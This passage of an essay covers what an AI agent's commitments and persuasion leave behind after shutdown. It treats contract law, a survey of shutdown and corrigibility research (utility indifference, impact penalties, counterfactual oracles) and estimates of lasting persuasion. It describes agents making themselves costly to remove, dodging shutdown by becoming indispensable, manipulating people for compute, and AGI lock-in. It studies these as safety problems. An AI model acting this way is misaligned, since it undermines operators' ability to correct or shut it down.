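An agent that runs a business day to day may also hire people. Suppose the hotel's agent interviews a night clerk, offers the job by email and agrees on a starting date. The clerk quits another job and moves across the state. The owner then cuts off the agent and wants to cancel the hire.

The hotel is the clerk's employer, because an AI agent can't be a party to a contract. In most American states, an employer can dismiss a worker at any time for almost any lawful reason, so the hotel could probably end the job cheaply once it had paid for any work done. The clerk may still have a claim under section 90. In 1981, the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed one by a pharmacist who had resigned from a job and turned down another offer to accept a position that the new employer then withdrew. Courts in some other states have been less willing to allow such claims. In many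 other countries, workers are entitled to notice or severance pay, which makes ending the job more expensive.

The details of the job may be hard to establish. If the agent promised a raise after three months or every Sunday off, the only record may be in a mailbox that nobody at the hotel has read. A manager who takes over the agent's work should search its messages and ask new employees what it told them.

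Calling a business "AI-run" can obscure who owes its workers' wages. A person or company normally has to hold the business's bank account and sign its lease, and workers can pursue them for unpaid wages. But if an anonymous operator pays people in cryptocurrency through an agent, a worker may have a valid claim and no way to find out whom to sue. Cutting off the agent could then remove the worker's only contact with the business.

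### Whether the promise still binds morally

Someone may have a moral duty, separate from any legal one, to keep a promise after the agent that made it is gone. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that a promise binds because the person making it deliberately leads someone else to expect something, knowing that they want to be sure of it. The agent can't keep the promise now, and it may never have been capable of having duties. But the hotel's owner used the agent to give assurances in the hotel's name, so the owner shares responsibility for the expectation.

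This account can also help when the owner never approved the promise. Scanlon holds that someone who carelessly leads another person to expect something must at least take reasonable steps to prevent the resulting loss, perhaps by warning or compensating them. Critics object that expectation can't create the duty to keep a promise, because expecting people to keep promises is reasonable only if promises already bind them. On a rival view, a promise gives the other person a right to performance, and the owner would be bound only if the agent had the power to grant that right. The expectation view seems more helpful to someone who has resigned from a job because of an unauthorised offer, since their loss is the same whatever the agent's instructions were.

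### Commitments that money can't end

An operator can end most commercial commitments by paying, because courts usually award money instead of ordering a buyer to complete a purchase. Many contracts set the price in advance, such as a fee for cancelling a booking or payment for a month's notice on a service. The operator can also negotiate, and a supplier with plenty of other customers may accept less than a court would award.

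Some commitments are harder to escape. If an agent validly agrees to sell a building, a court may order the owner to hand it over, because the buyer can't get an identical one elsewhere. An operator also can't take back a trade secret that a competitor has already read. If the agent publishes the company's software under a typical open-source licence, people who have copies can keep using them under that licence. If the agent settles a dispute by giving up the company's right to sue, the company usually can't revive the claim just because it changed its mind.

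Another example in the Restatement is a power given as security. Suppose that the hotel borrows money to buy a van and gives the lender the power to sell the van if the hotel doesn't repay. The hotel can't revoke this power as it could revoke an employee's authority, because the power exists to protect the lender. The hotel can still end the power by repaying the loan, though it may not have the money.

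### Burdens on the operator and power for the agent

Commitments that outlast an agent mostly burden the operator without giving the agent any further control. The agent's choice still costs the hotel money, but the agent can't inspect the bathrobes, complain about the stitching or sue the manufacturer. If the hotel and the manufacturer renegotiate, the owner makes the decisions.

A contract that pays other people to carry out an agent's plans can come closer to giving the agent lasting power. Suppose that before the cut-off, the hotel's agent hired a publicity firm to publish a monthly article for two years, based on an outline the agent wrote. The firm may keep following the outline after the agent is gone. The agent can't adapt it to new events, and the owner can change the instructions or pay to end the contract, so control has passed to the owner. But if the agent paid in advance and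 nobody at the hotel knows about the contract, the articles could keep appearing for two years without anyone there having chosen them.

A contract that pays for another copy of the agent to run elsewhere is different, because that copy can still make new decisions after the owner shuts down the first. An agent could also make itself expensive to remove by signing long contracts that work only with its software. If leaving those contracts would cost $200,000, the owner might keep an agent they would otherwise replace. None of the disputes described here involved such a plan, and a badly chosen long contract could have the same effect by accident.

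### Notice, limits and expiry clauses

When operators cut off an agent, they should also write to everyone it had unfinished business with. The message should give the date the agent stopped, a person to contact, the orders the operator will honour, and the offers it withdraws. Under section 3.11, such a message makes it unreasonable for a supplier to accept later orders from the old agent. It also lets suppliers stop spending on orders the operator wants to cancel. An operator may be liable for a third party's loss if it knows that the third party is relying on a mistaken belief about the agent's authority and makes no reasonable effort to correct that belief.

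Spending limits set in advance can reduce the damage, but they should cover the total the agent has committed to and not yet paid. A limit on the hotel's payment card would not have stopped the bathrobe order if the manufacturer bills after delivery, and a limit of $5,000 per order would not prevent eight orders of $5,000 each. The owner should also tell regular suppliers about the limit, since a supplier that doesn't know of it may be able to enforce an order that exceeds it.

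The software can ask a person to approve orders above a certain amount. *Delegating to Machines* (Mathews, Radke and colleagues, 2026) points out that these approvals are also evidence that the order was authorised. It warns that people who receive too many requests approve them all without reading them, so it seems better to ask only about large orders, long contracts and anything that would be hard to reverse.

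An expiry clause ends a commitment unless a person renews it. The hotel's agent could state in every order that the offer lapses if the supplier does not accept within two days, and limit standing orders to three months. For custom-made goods, it could negotiate a right to cancel for a fixed fee. Suppliers may charge more for such terms or refuse them. Automatic expiry can also end something useful, such as an insurance policy, if nobody remembers to renew it, so it suits routine purchases better than essential services.

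Businesses that trade with each other regularly could agree on such terms in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for automated dealings between businesses, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute (ELI) had not approved their May 2026 draft. In 2025 it adopted model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers.

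Holloway's owner still wants the green cloth, so the mill needs only a short call on Tuesday afternoon to confirm the order and name an employee who can answer questions. The buckle maker also needs a call, because although the haggling stopped at noon without a deal, the agent's last offer may still be open and the buckle maker could accept it on Wednesday morning.

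## Whether a shutdown rule can cover what an agent leaves behind

Phoning the mill and the buckle maker deals with commitments one at a time, after the agent has been shut down. AI safety researchers have tried to work out in advance what conditions an agent must meet for people to shut it down safely. Most of these conditions concern whether the agent stops rather than what it has already changed.

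An invented case can test all of them. A company runs two small ferries to an island. Its AI agent recommends selling both and buying one large ferry, and spends a month answering the five directors' questions. On Monday the directors vote for the plan. On Tuesday the managing director presses the off switch, and the agent stops at once. The directors still believe in the plan, and in spring they sell the small ferries.

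### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. Such an agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or switch it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

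To get a problem small enough for mathematics, they then consider an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it picks the action with the highest expected number. The function should meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
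4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The ferry agent can meet all five conditions. It stopped when told to, left the button alone, built no other agents and did its job until Tuesday. None of the conditions covers what the directors believe. The wider definition does forbid manipulation, but the agent would not have broken that rule if it gave honest reasons.

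Soares and colleagues found no utility function that meets every condition. The attempt they examine most closely, utility indifference, pays the agent compensation for being shut down:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if somebody does

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

Here U_N scores the normal task, U_S scores shutting down properly, and E is the expected value. The compensation f makes the agent expect the same value whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't use any resources to make a press more or less likely. It also makes the agent behave, until a press, exactly as if the button will never be pressed. One bad result is that the agent won't use any resources to make the machinery it builds respond to the button.

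This partly helps the ferry company. An indifferent agent gives no weight to futures in which it is off, so it has no reason to rush the vote through before a shutdown. But it also would not give up even the smallest advantage to leave the directors with a plan they could easily abandon once it is off.

Soares and colleagues also ask what "shut down" should mean for an agent that has begun to construct a building. If the agent immediately drops the controls of its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it must first take down what it has built, parts of the agent have to keep running for hours or days. Persuasion makes this problem worse, because the ferry agent would have to stay on and argue the directors out of the plan to undo its effect on them. It would then be influencing them further after its operator wanted it to stop.

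Recent work has mostly narrowed the problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires only that, in specified circumstances, an agent obey shutdown requests and not try to prevent them. It treats the ban on deception as a separate matter. Narrowing the problem is a reasonable way to make progress, but even a full solution to the narrower problem would not address the ferry plan.

Vincent Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), proposes building an AI whose main goal is to be shut down. The AI is kept inside a weak inner barrier, with a shutdown button just outside it. A safety proof would have to assume that the AI becomes able to break through and press the button before it can do anything dangerous, such as manipulating people. This assumption fits persuasion poorly, because chatbots already change people's minds without breaking through any barrier.

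### When shutdown prevents harm

A shutdown can go exactly as intended and still leave people worse off. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives three conditions that together rule this out, at least on average. Let U be how well things go for the human, with zero as neutral, and let U_off be how well they would go if the agent shut down.

- **Obedience:** P(agent shuts down | human asks) = 1. This includes any helper agents.
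- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, E[U] < E[U_off].
- **Caution:** E[U_off] ≥ 0.

Whenever letting the agent continue looks worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks it to shut down and an obedient agent does, so the expected result is never worse than shutdown. Caution makes shutdown at least neutral, so the expected result is at least neutral too.

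Caution is the condition that covers the ferry plan, because U_off includes whatever the directors do after the agent is shut down. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of gaining £3 million and a 40% chance of losing £6 million. Its expected value is £1.8 million minus £2.4 million, a loss of £600,000, so the agent was not cautious even though it obeyed instantly. With an 80% chance of success, the plan would be worth £1.2 million on average, and the agent would count as cautious. Caution therefore allows an agent to leave influence behind as long as the expected result isn't harmful.

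Vigilance helps much less once the directors have voted. Suppose that keeping the agent on to manage the changeover would cut the expected loss to £400,000. Shutdown would then look worse, and a vigilant managing director would have no reason to shut the agent down. Carey and Everitt added caution to close this loophole, in which an agent avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Caution and vigilance both depend on what the human actually values. Carey and Everitt admit that if designers could write that down, they could simply build an agent to pursue it. The conditions also permit some manipulation if enough good comes with it. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

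Carey and Everitt write that shutdown should ideally end an agent's influence on the world and return control to the user. Shutdown could not literally end the influence of an agent that has ever given anyone advice. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating caution with measures of impact, which don't require a full account of human values.

### Two measures of impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on. They give the AI the utility function

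U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures impact and μ sets how much impact matters. To calculate R, they describe the world by a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Writing X for "the AI was switched on", ¬X for "it was not", and V for one possible combination of those facts,

R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

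Suppose R measures the agent's effect on a single fact, whether the company still owns its small ferries next year. If the chance is 90% without the agent and 20% with it, R is 0.7. If the task is worth at most 1 and μ is 10, advising the directors scores at best 1 − 7 = −6, while staying silent scores about 0, so the agent says nothing. Switching the agent off on Tuesday doesn't lower R, because the comparison also covers next year. This penalty is close to the definition of residual influence.

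The measure has a gap because the AI calculates R from its own predictions, so effects it could not foresee hardly count. Armstrong and Levinstein intend this, and give the example of an AI that happens to swing a very close election by its choice of breakfast for one capricious voter.

Their larger worry is that the penalty may forbid every action. Even the news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy or later AI research. An operator could lower μ until the AI starts to act, but the AI may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

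One of their remedies is to exempt the AI's message, O, from the penalty:

R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

The comparison is now with a world where a random text generator happened to send the same message. The directors read the same advice in both worlds and have the same 20% chance of keeping the small ferries, so the advice contributes 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. With this exemption, the AI still can't act by other routes. But Armstrong and Levinstein say that the exemption doesn't make the message safe, and an adviser influences people almost entirely through its messages.

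Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looks at the agent's own abilities instead of the whole world. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue but uses as a gauge. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could go on to score after taking action a in situation s. With ∅ for doing nothing,

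penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for the task, and λ sets the agent's caution. The idea is that breaking a vase or jamming a door changes what an agent could achieve on many goals, including the correct one the designer failed to specify. In small simulated worlds, agents with this penalty avoided wedging a crate in a corner. Those that looked several steps ahead also left their off switch working. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five could be enough.

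In this example, the ferry agent has two auxiliary goals, keeping cash in the bank and keeping the small ferries sailing. Each can earn 1 point a day. If the agent convinces the directors today, nothing changes until tomorrow. From then on, the cash goal can earn only a third of a point a day and the ferry goal can earn nothing.

| Auxiliary goal | Best score if the agent does nothing | Best score if it persuades the directors | Difference |
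|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, agent has ten days left | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Ferries, agent has ten days left | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Cash, agent goes off tonight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ferries, agent goes off tonight | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With ten days left, the penalty is 15, or 0.75 after dividing by the total of 20. With one day left, it is zero, although the directors will sell the same ferries in either case. Looking further ahead doesn't help when both futures end in shutdown, because an agent that is off can't score on any goal, so nothing that happens afterwards can change its scores.

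The penalty is exactly zero only if the agent is certain it will be shut down. If it had a one-in-ten chance of working the other nine days, the penalty would be 1.5 out of 3.8, or about 0.39. Designers cannot easily remove the feature that causes this problem, because it also protects the off switch. An agent that dodges shutdown could achieve far more on almost every goal, so the penalty for dodging is large.

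*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses a different weakness, the choice of λ. It extends the penalty to other scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, which guarantees limits on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. But this adjustment depends on seeing the outcomes, and the ferry plan's results will arrive long after the agent has stopped.

### Measures that include other people

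Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, point out that Turner's method considers only the agent's own future abilities. They study side effects on what people know and believe. In their setup, a human acts after the robot has finished, and the robot receives an extra reward at the end in proportion to how well the human can expect to do from there. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) had developed this approach for physical side effects in *Be Considerate*.

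In one simulated kitchen, the quickest route would have knocked over a "wet floor" sign, and the human would have slipped. The robot with the extra reward walked around the sign. In another, the robot closed a cupboard containing expired food because a human who saw the food would have eaten it and become ill.

This measure does cover the ferry plan, because it counts the directors' prospects after the agent's last day. It can also avoid penalizing good advice. But the robot needs an estimate of what people want and how they will act, and in the experiments the researchers wrote the possible human behaviours by hand. The cupboard example is also slightly worrying because the robot did well by hiding a true fact. An agent with the same reward might keep a true but discouraging report from the directors for their own good.

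*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines several of these ideas. Its agent has five aims, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and, last, doing its task. The weights on these aims are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing at a higher-ranked aim. Nayebi proves that such an agent meets versions of Soares's conditions, and that small errors in learning the aims cause only a limited chance of failure.

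The ferry agent could still pass. The truthfulness aim requires each statement to be true of the current situation, so a one-sided selection of true facts satisfies it. The impact aim is a variant of Turner's penalty that compares scores for the state of the world before and after an action. A designer could make persuasion count as impact by including a score that tracks the directors' opinions. But the impact aim ranks above the task, so the agent would then avoid changing those opinions, however good its advice.

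Nayebi also proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. An agent can obey every shutdown condition and still leave people worse off. To show that this design benefits people, Nayebi has to assume Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution, and therefore that what remains after shutdown is acceptable.

### An oracle that is off before anyone reads its answer

An oracle AI only answers questions, but it can still affect the world through its answers. If its reward depends on being right, it may have an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle to remove that incentive.

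The oracle writes an answer and a random draw decides what happens to it. Usually the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs, in which nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In symbols, the reward is

reward = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for an honest estimate. The oracle earns the most by answering E(F | E), the value it expects if nobody reads the answer.

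Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with 26 invented companies whose profits depended partly on the published forecast. A company's actual profit was 70% of what it would have made without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the counterfactual oracle learns to forecast 6, and the actual profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for matching the actual profit would forecast 10.5, because investors' response to that forecast would bring the actual profit to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

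The design removes the oracle's reason to choose an answer for its effects. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why with a diagram in which nothing in the actual world can affect the reward. But the answer still has effects, and an honest forecast still raised profit from 6 to 7.8. The oracle is off before anyone reads its answer, so all its influence on readers is residual influence.

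It also suits some questions better than others. If the ferry directors ask how much the large ferry would earn and the answer is erased, the automatic system can score it only if the company buys the ferry without having seen it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the AI uses for planning, so real users always get their answer.

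Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers, such as yes or no. That leaves little room for manipulation, but the directors would also have no explanation of the answer to examine.

Newer proposals have the same limit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that a question often has several self-fulfilling answers. It tries to remove the oracle's choice among them, while accepting that the answer will have influence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that the consequences of its answers never feed back into its training. Both proposals would make a system less likely to steer people on purpose, but they wouldn't change what the ferry directors do with an honest answer.

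### Advice is supposed to last

A rule against all residual influence would forbid most useful advice. Suppose a company's directors are choosing between two ferries, and the right choice is worth £1 million more than the wrong one. They would choose correctly 50% of the time by themselves and 80% of the time with the agent's advice, so the advice is worth 0.3 × £1 million, or £300,000. The agent's influence on the decision is the same 0.3 increase in the probability of a correct choice. A rule that capped this influence at 0.01 would cap the value of the advice at £10,000, and a rule that allowed no influence would make the advice worthless.

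Such a rule would still allow some services, like live captions that nobody needs after the meeting. It would rule out advice, teaching and research, since people pay for them in order to act differently later. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this. They want low *negative* impact, and they measure impact in general only because nobody can list the negative kinds in advance.

One solution is to allow the effects that the operator asked for and forbid others. The ferry agent could try to change the directors' minds about ferries, but not about renewing its own contract. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a formal version for an AI that picks one stock from a thousand. The operator later announces whether the pick did best, and the penalty is calculated by comparing only worlds in which it did. The AI can then improve its chance of picking the best stock, but the world afterwards must look like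 one in which a random pick had happened to do best.

This works best when effects are easy to separate, and they often aren't. If the large ferry's timetable depends on the agent's scheduling software, a vote for the ferry is also a vote for keeping the agent. The requested effect may itself be the harmful one. Soares and colleagues also object to lists of forbidden behaviour in general, because an agent with a reason to mislead people will look for ways to do so that the list's definitions miss.

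Another possibility is to get the directors' informed consent before the agent starts. They would be told what its instructions are, which decisions it will try to influence and which of those would be hard to reverse. Boards take advice all the time, so this would add little to their work. But the islanders who rely on the early sailing would not have consented. And if the agent supplies most of the information, it can also influence whether the directors consent.

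A rule could instead judge influence by how the agent achieved it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and people's autonomy, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence. By this test, the ferry plan stands if the agent argued for it fairly. If the agent hid a survey of the islanders, the directors should see the survey and vote again.

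This option seems the most workable of the three, because it leaves good advice alone and tells the operator what to correct. It still needs a record of the conversations and someone able to judge them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. This option also does nothing about honest mistakes. A fair argument based on a wrong passenger forecast could still bankrupt the company.

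Switching an agent off doesn't undo its influence on people it has already persuaded, so some of the protection has to come before it acts. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that where designers can't guarantee a stop from inside an agent, regulators should rely on gates and permissions that limit what the agent can do before anyone needs to stop it. The paper is about agents that resist shutdown, but its argument applies equally to an agent that shuts down when told to but has already persuaded people. For example, a ferry company advised by an agent could require an independent case against any plan that is hard to reverse, and a second vote if it switches the agent off before carrying out the plan.

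The second vote should not come too soon, because the same directors would probably vote the same way on Wednesday. In the persuasion experiments, most of an AI's effect on people's opinions faded within months, so a vote held months later would reflect more of the directors' own judgement. But that vote can change the outcome only if the company still owns the small ferries.

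## How large these legacies could be

The ferry agent had to convince only five directors, but an agent inside a popular chatbot might talk to a million people. Its legacy would depend on how many of them still thought or voted differently months after the cut-off. Nobody has measured this for a real agent, but the persuasion experiments provide enough data for a rough estimate.

### An estimate for persuaded people

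The estimate multiplies four numbers:

people still changed = N × m × d × r

- N is the number of people the agent reaches, such as everyone who uses the chatbot.
- m is the share of them who meet a persuasive attempt.
- d is the immediate effect, meaning how many more people in a hundred take the agent's side after the attempt than would have done so without it.
- r is retention, the share of that effect still measurable later.

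Each number is applied to what remains after the one before it, so halving any of them halves the total. A brilliant persuader whom few people hear out can therefore leave less influence behind than a mediocre one with a large audience. The total is also net of the people an agent pushes the other way. If an agent wins over 25 people in a hundred and drives 4 to the other side, d is 21 in a hundred.

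Exposure, m, is easy to overestimate. On the assistant that Velez and colleagues built, 0.04% of conversations concerned abortion, 0.3% immigration and 0.7% the war in Iran. They also cite Anthropic's figures for its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations touched on elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation. The share of people who ever raise such a subject is higher, because each person has many conversations, but most users will still go a long time without bringing up politics with an agent that doesn't raise it first.

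### One million users

Suppose that all one million users have the kind of open conversation that shifted 21 votes in a hundred on basic income. Velez and colleagues did not measure how long that shift lasted, so the retention figure here, 14% after about ten months, is borrowed from Hackenburg and colleagues. With that figure,

1,000,000 × 1 × 0.21 × 0.14 = 29,400

About 29,000 people would still be on the agent's side who would otherwise not have been.

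For covert persuasion, the measured effect was 1 vote in a hundred. That average already includes the 40% of users who never met the subject, so it stands for m and d together:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.14 = 1,400

The covert effect could also be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 points against the agent's side to 3.7 points towards it. With the same fading, the result could be anywhere from 2,200 people moved against the agent's side to 5,200 moved towards it.

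Borrowing the retention figure adds uncertainty because the two studies covered different countries and issues, and the 14% describes ratings on a 100-point scale, not votes. A small lasting change in someone's rating affects their vote only if it moves them between opposing and supporting, so changes in votes could last better or worse than changes in ratings. The uncertainty in the retention estimate alone, roughly 3 to 26%, would put the open total anywhere between 6,000 and 55,000. For covert persuasion, 14% may be too high, since the effect of a passing remark could wear off within days.

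The most important assumption is that all one million people listen to the whole argument. If only one in twenty did, the open total would fall to about 1,500, almost the same as the covert total. For comparison, the largest petition to save GPT-4o drew about 24,000 signatures from a far larger audience, though signing a petition takes more conviction than answering a survey.

### When persuaded people persuade others

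The secretary of the cycling club, whom Holloway's agent persuaded, recommended the bags to two other members. The spread factor, R, is the average number of further people whom each persuaded person persuades. If R is 0.5, then 100 persuaded people persuade another 50, who persuade 25, and so on. The total for each person the agent persuades directly is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

which comes to 2 when R is 0.5. Multiplying the two earlier totals by this factor gives:

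| Spread factor R | Multiplier | Open conversation | Covert persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 29,400 | 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 58,800 | 2,800 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 294,000 | 14,000 |

The larger totals include people who never used the chatbot. They are also calculated on the assumption that an opinion picked up from a friend lasts as long as one picked up from the chatbot, which none of the experiments tested.

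The sum has a limit only if R is below 1, because each round is then smaller than the one before. If R is 1, every round is as large as the first, and the total grows for as long as people keep talking. If R is 1.1, the tenth round is 2.6 times the size of the original group, and the spread slows only when few people are left who don't already hold the opinion.

A standard model of epidemics gives an idea of where it would stop. If people mix at random and anyone can catch the opinion once, the share of the population that eventually does, z, satisfies

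z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

The equation gives about 18% for R = 1.1 and about 58% for R = 1.5. It does not include the number of people the agent persuaded directly. Once such a spread is well under way, cutting off the agent makes little difference to the final total.

Small errors in R also matter more as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the multiplier only from 2 to about 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the multiplier from 10 to 20.

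These experiments did not measure R, but the available evidence suggests it is usually well below 1. Ordinary members of the public moved their conversation partners by 4.7 points. If that means roughly one changed mind in 21 conversations, each persuaded person would need to hold about 21 serious conversations on the subject to bring R up to 1, and few people argue about basic income that often. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that friends may be more persuasive than the strangers in the experiment. But Bengio and colleagues report that when AI companies investigated influence campaigns that used their models, they found little sign that people shared the content widely.

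R is likely to be higher where people gain something by recruiting others. Holders of the cryptocurrency that Truth Terminal endorsed profit when others buy it. Users who posted prompts for spiral personas were sharing something meant to be copied. Even in these cases, R would probably not stay high, since the most receptive people tend to join early.

### Orders, web pages and names

Open commitments are easier to estimate, because somebody has usually set a spending limit. Suppose an agent places four orders a week at its limit of $5,000 each, and suppliers take six weeks to deliver. At any moment it has 4 × 6 × $5,000, or $120,000, outstanding. A limit on the total outstanding could reduce this to $50,000. The hotel that cancelled its bathrobe order on Tuesday owed about half the price, so cancelling $50,000 of orders at a similar stage would cost around $26,000.

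If a developer withdrew a model that 10,000 businesses used in this way, up to $500 million in orders could be open that day. The businesses would have placed most of these orders anyway. If 2% of the $500 million went on things they would not otherwise have bought, the agents' own contribution would be $10 million, and this would shrink as deliveries arrived. However, a spending limit doesn't cap every liability. Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told a customer, even though the chatbot had spent no money.

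Average readership is nearly useless for describing an agent's published texts, because a few texts can get most of the readers. One search company estimates that more than 96% of web pages get no visitors from Google, so an agent that published 1,000 pages might have about 35 that get any. Suppose those pages follow a common pattern for popularity, in which the second most popular page gets half as many readers as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. The top five pages would then have 55% of the readers. An operator could assess most of the agent's written legacy by checking those five, but could hardly have predicted which five they would be. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that, for online content generally, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does.

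Agents' reputations vary just as widely. Three quarters of the Moltbook accounts that seemed to run by themselves became inactive within the forum's first two weeks, while Truth Terminal gained about 250,000 followers. The eBay experiment suggests a premium of about 8% for an ordinary trading name. A seller with £100,000 a year in sales would gain up to £8,000 in the first year by inheriting such a name, and less after that.

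### Close votes and small committees

How much 29,000 people matter depends on what they decide and when. A vote held soon after the conversations would capture the full effect, and the result would stand even after the opinions faded. In the open case, if a million people voted on the day of their conversation, 210,000 of them would support the agent's side because of it. If they voted a month later and about 39% of the effect remained, as in the earlier experiments with GPT-4o, 82,000 would.

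Each voter who changes sides changes the winning margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. If all one million vote, the 29,000 who remain after ten months would change the margin by about 6 percentage points. The 1,400 from covert persuasion would change it by 0.3 points, and few large votes are that close. On the day of persuasion, the covert effect, if real, would change the margin by 2 points. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

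As a rough calculation, suppose the yes vote in a referendum is equally likely to land anywhere between 40 and 60%. Adding one percentage point to the yes vote then changes the result only if yes would otherwise have received between 49 and 50%, which happens one time in twenty.

An agent that talks with five committee members can plausibly do more to change a decision than a covert campaign aimed at a million voters. Suppose each of five directors is equally likely to vote for or against a plan, independently of the others, and a conversation with the agent has the same effect as in the experiment. Each director's chance of voting yes rises from 50 to 71%, and the chance of a majority rises from 50 to 85%. If they voted ten months later, after the effect had faded as usual, the chance of a majority would be about 55%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real directors discuss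 plans with each other and may know the subject much better than survey participants.

One well-placed person can also influence many others. *Decision shapers*, a study of places where citizens vote directly on laws, compared narrow wins by parliamentary candidates who supported a measure with narrow wins by candidates who opposed it. The study estimates that electing the supporter raised the yes vote in the later referendum by about 8.7 points. That is more than eight times the effect of the covert chatbot, though the estimate applies only to close races and a subset of referendums.

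### Decisions that outlast the opinions behind them

A new law can remain in force long after most voters have forgotten the arguments for it. *How long do policy changes matter?* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tests this with more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on since 1900, comparing those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. The two groups should be similar in other respects, since luck largely decides a result within 2.5 points of the threshold.

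A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed the first time, so the outcome of one vote still made a difference of about 40 percentage points. The gap narrowed somewhat in the early decades, as some failed proposals passed at a later attempt, and then changed little.

Freitas-Groff found no sign that people came to like a policy because it had passed. The best explanation was that attention moved elsewhere, so the policy stayed in place whether or not voters still wanted it. An agent's legacy could likewise last without anyone defending it.

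This can be combined with the earlier calculation. If a covert campaign has a 5% chance of changing a referendum's result, and the result makes a 40-point difference a century later, there is a 2% chance that the law then differs because of the campaign. That chance is small, but the law would affect everyone in the state, long after the 1,400 people had changed their minds again or died.

Some losing sides try again. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied votes on buying land for conservation. Towns where a proposal narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more such votes than towns where one narrowly passed, and approved about 0.28 more. Later votes therefore made up for more than a quarter of the initial defeats. Freitas-Groff also found less persistence where a policy could be expected to attract more interest after the vote.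 This means that a controversial decision, if people still remember it, is easier to reverse than an obscure one.

Election results can also sustain themselves. According to *Long-term consequences of election results*, an American district that narrowly elects a representative from one party is more likely than not to be represented by that party a decade later. For the Senate and the lower chambers of state legislatures, this was still true after three decades. Similarly, if an agent persuades a board to hire a particular chief executive, that person may spend ten years choosing the other managers.

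### How temporary power can become lasting

People with power can also try to make it last. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses the extreme case, lock-in, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), drawing on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of society as locked in once uncertainty about its long-run form drops sharply. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could take over the work of running institutions.

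In their central example, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident destroys them all. If later versions seem to drift from the constitution, it reloads the original to check them. Human institutions have never had such a safeguard, because their founders die and successors reinterpret the rules.

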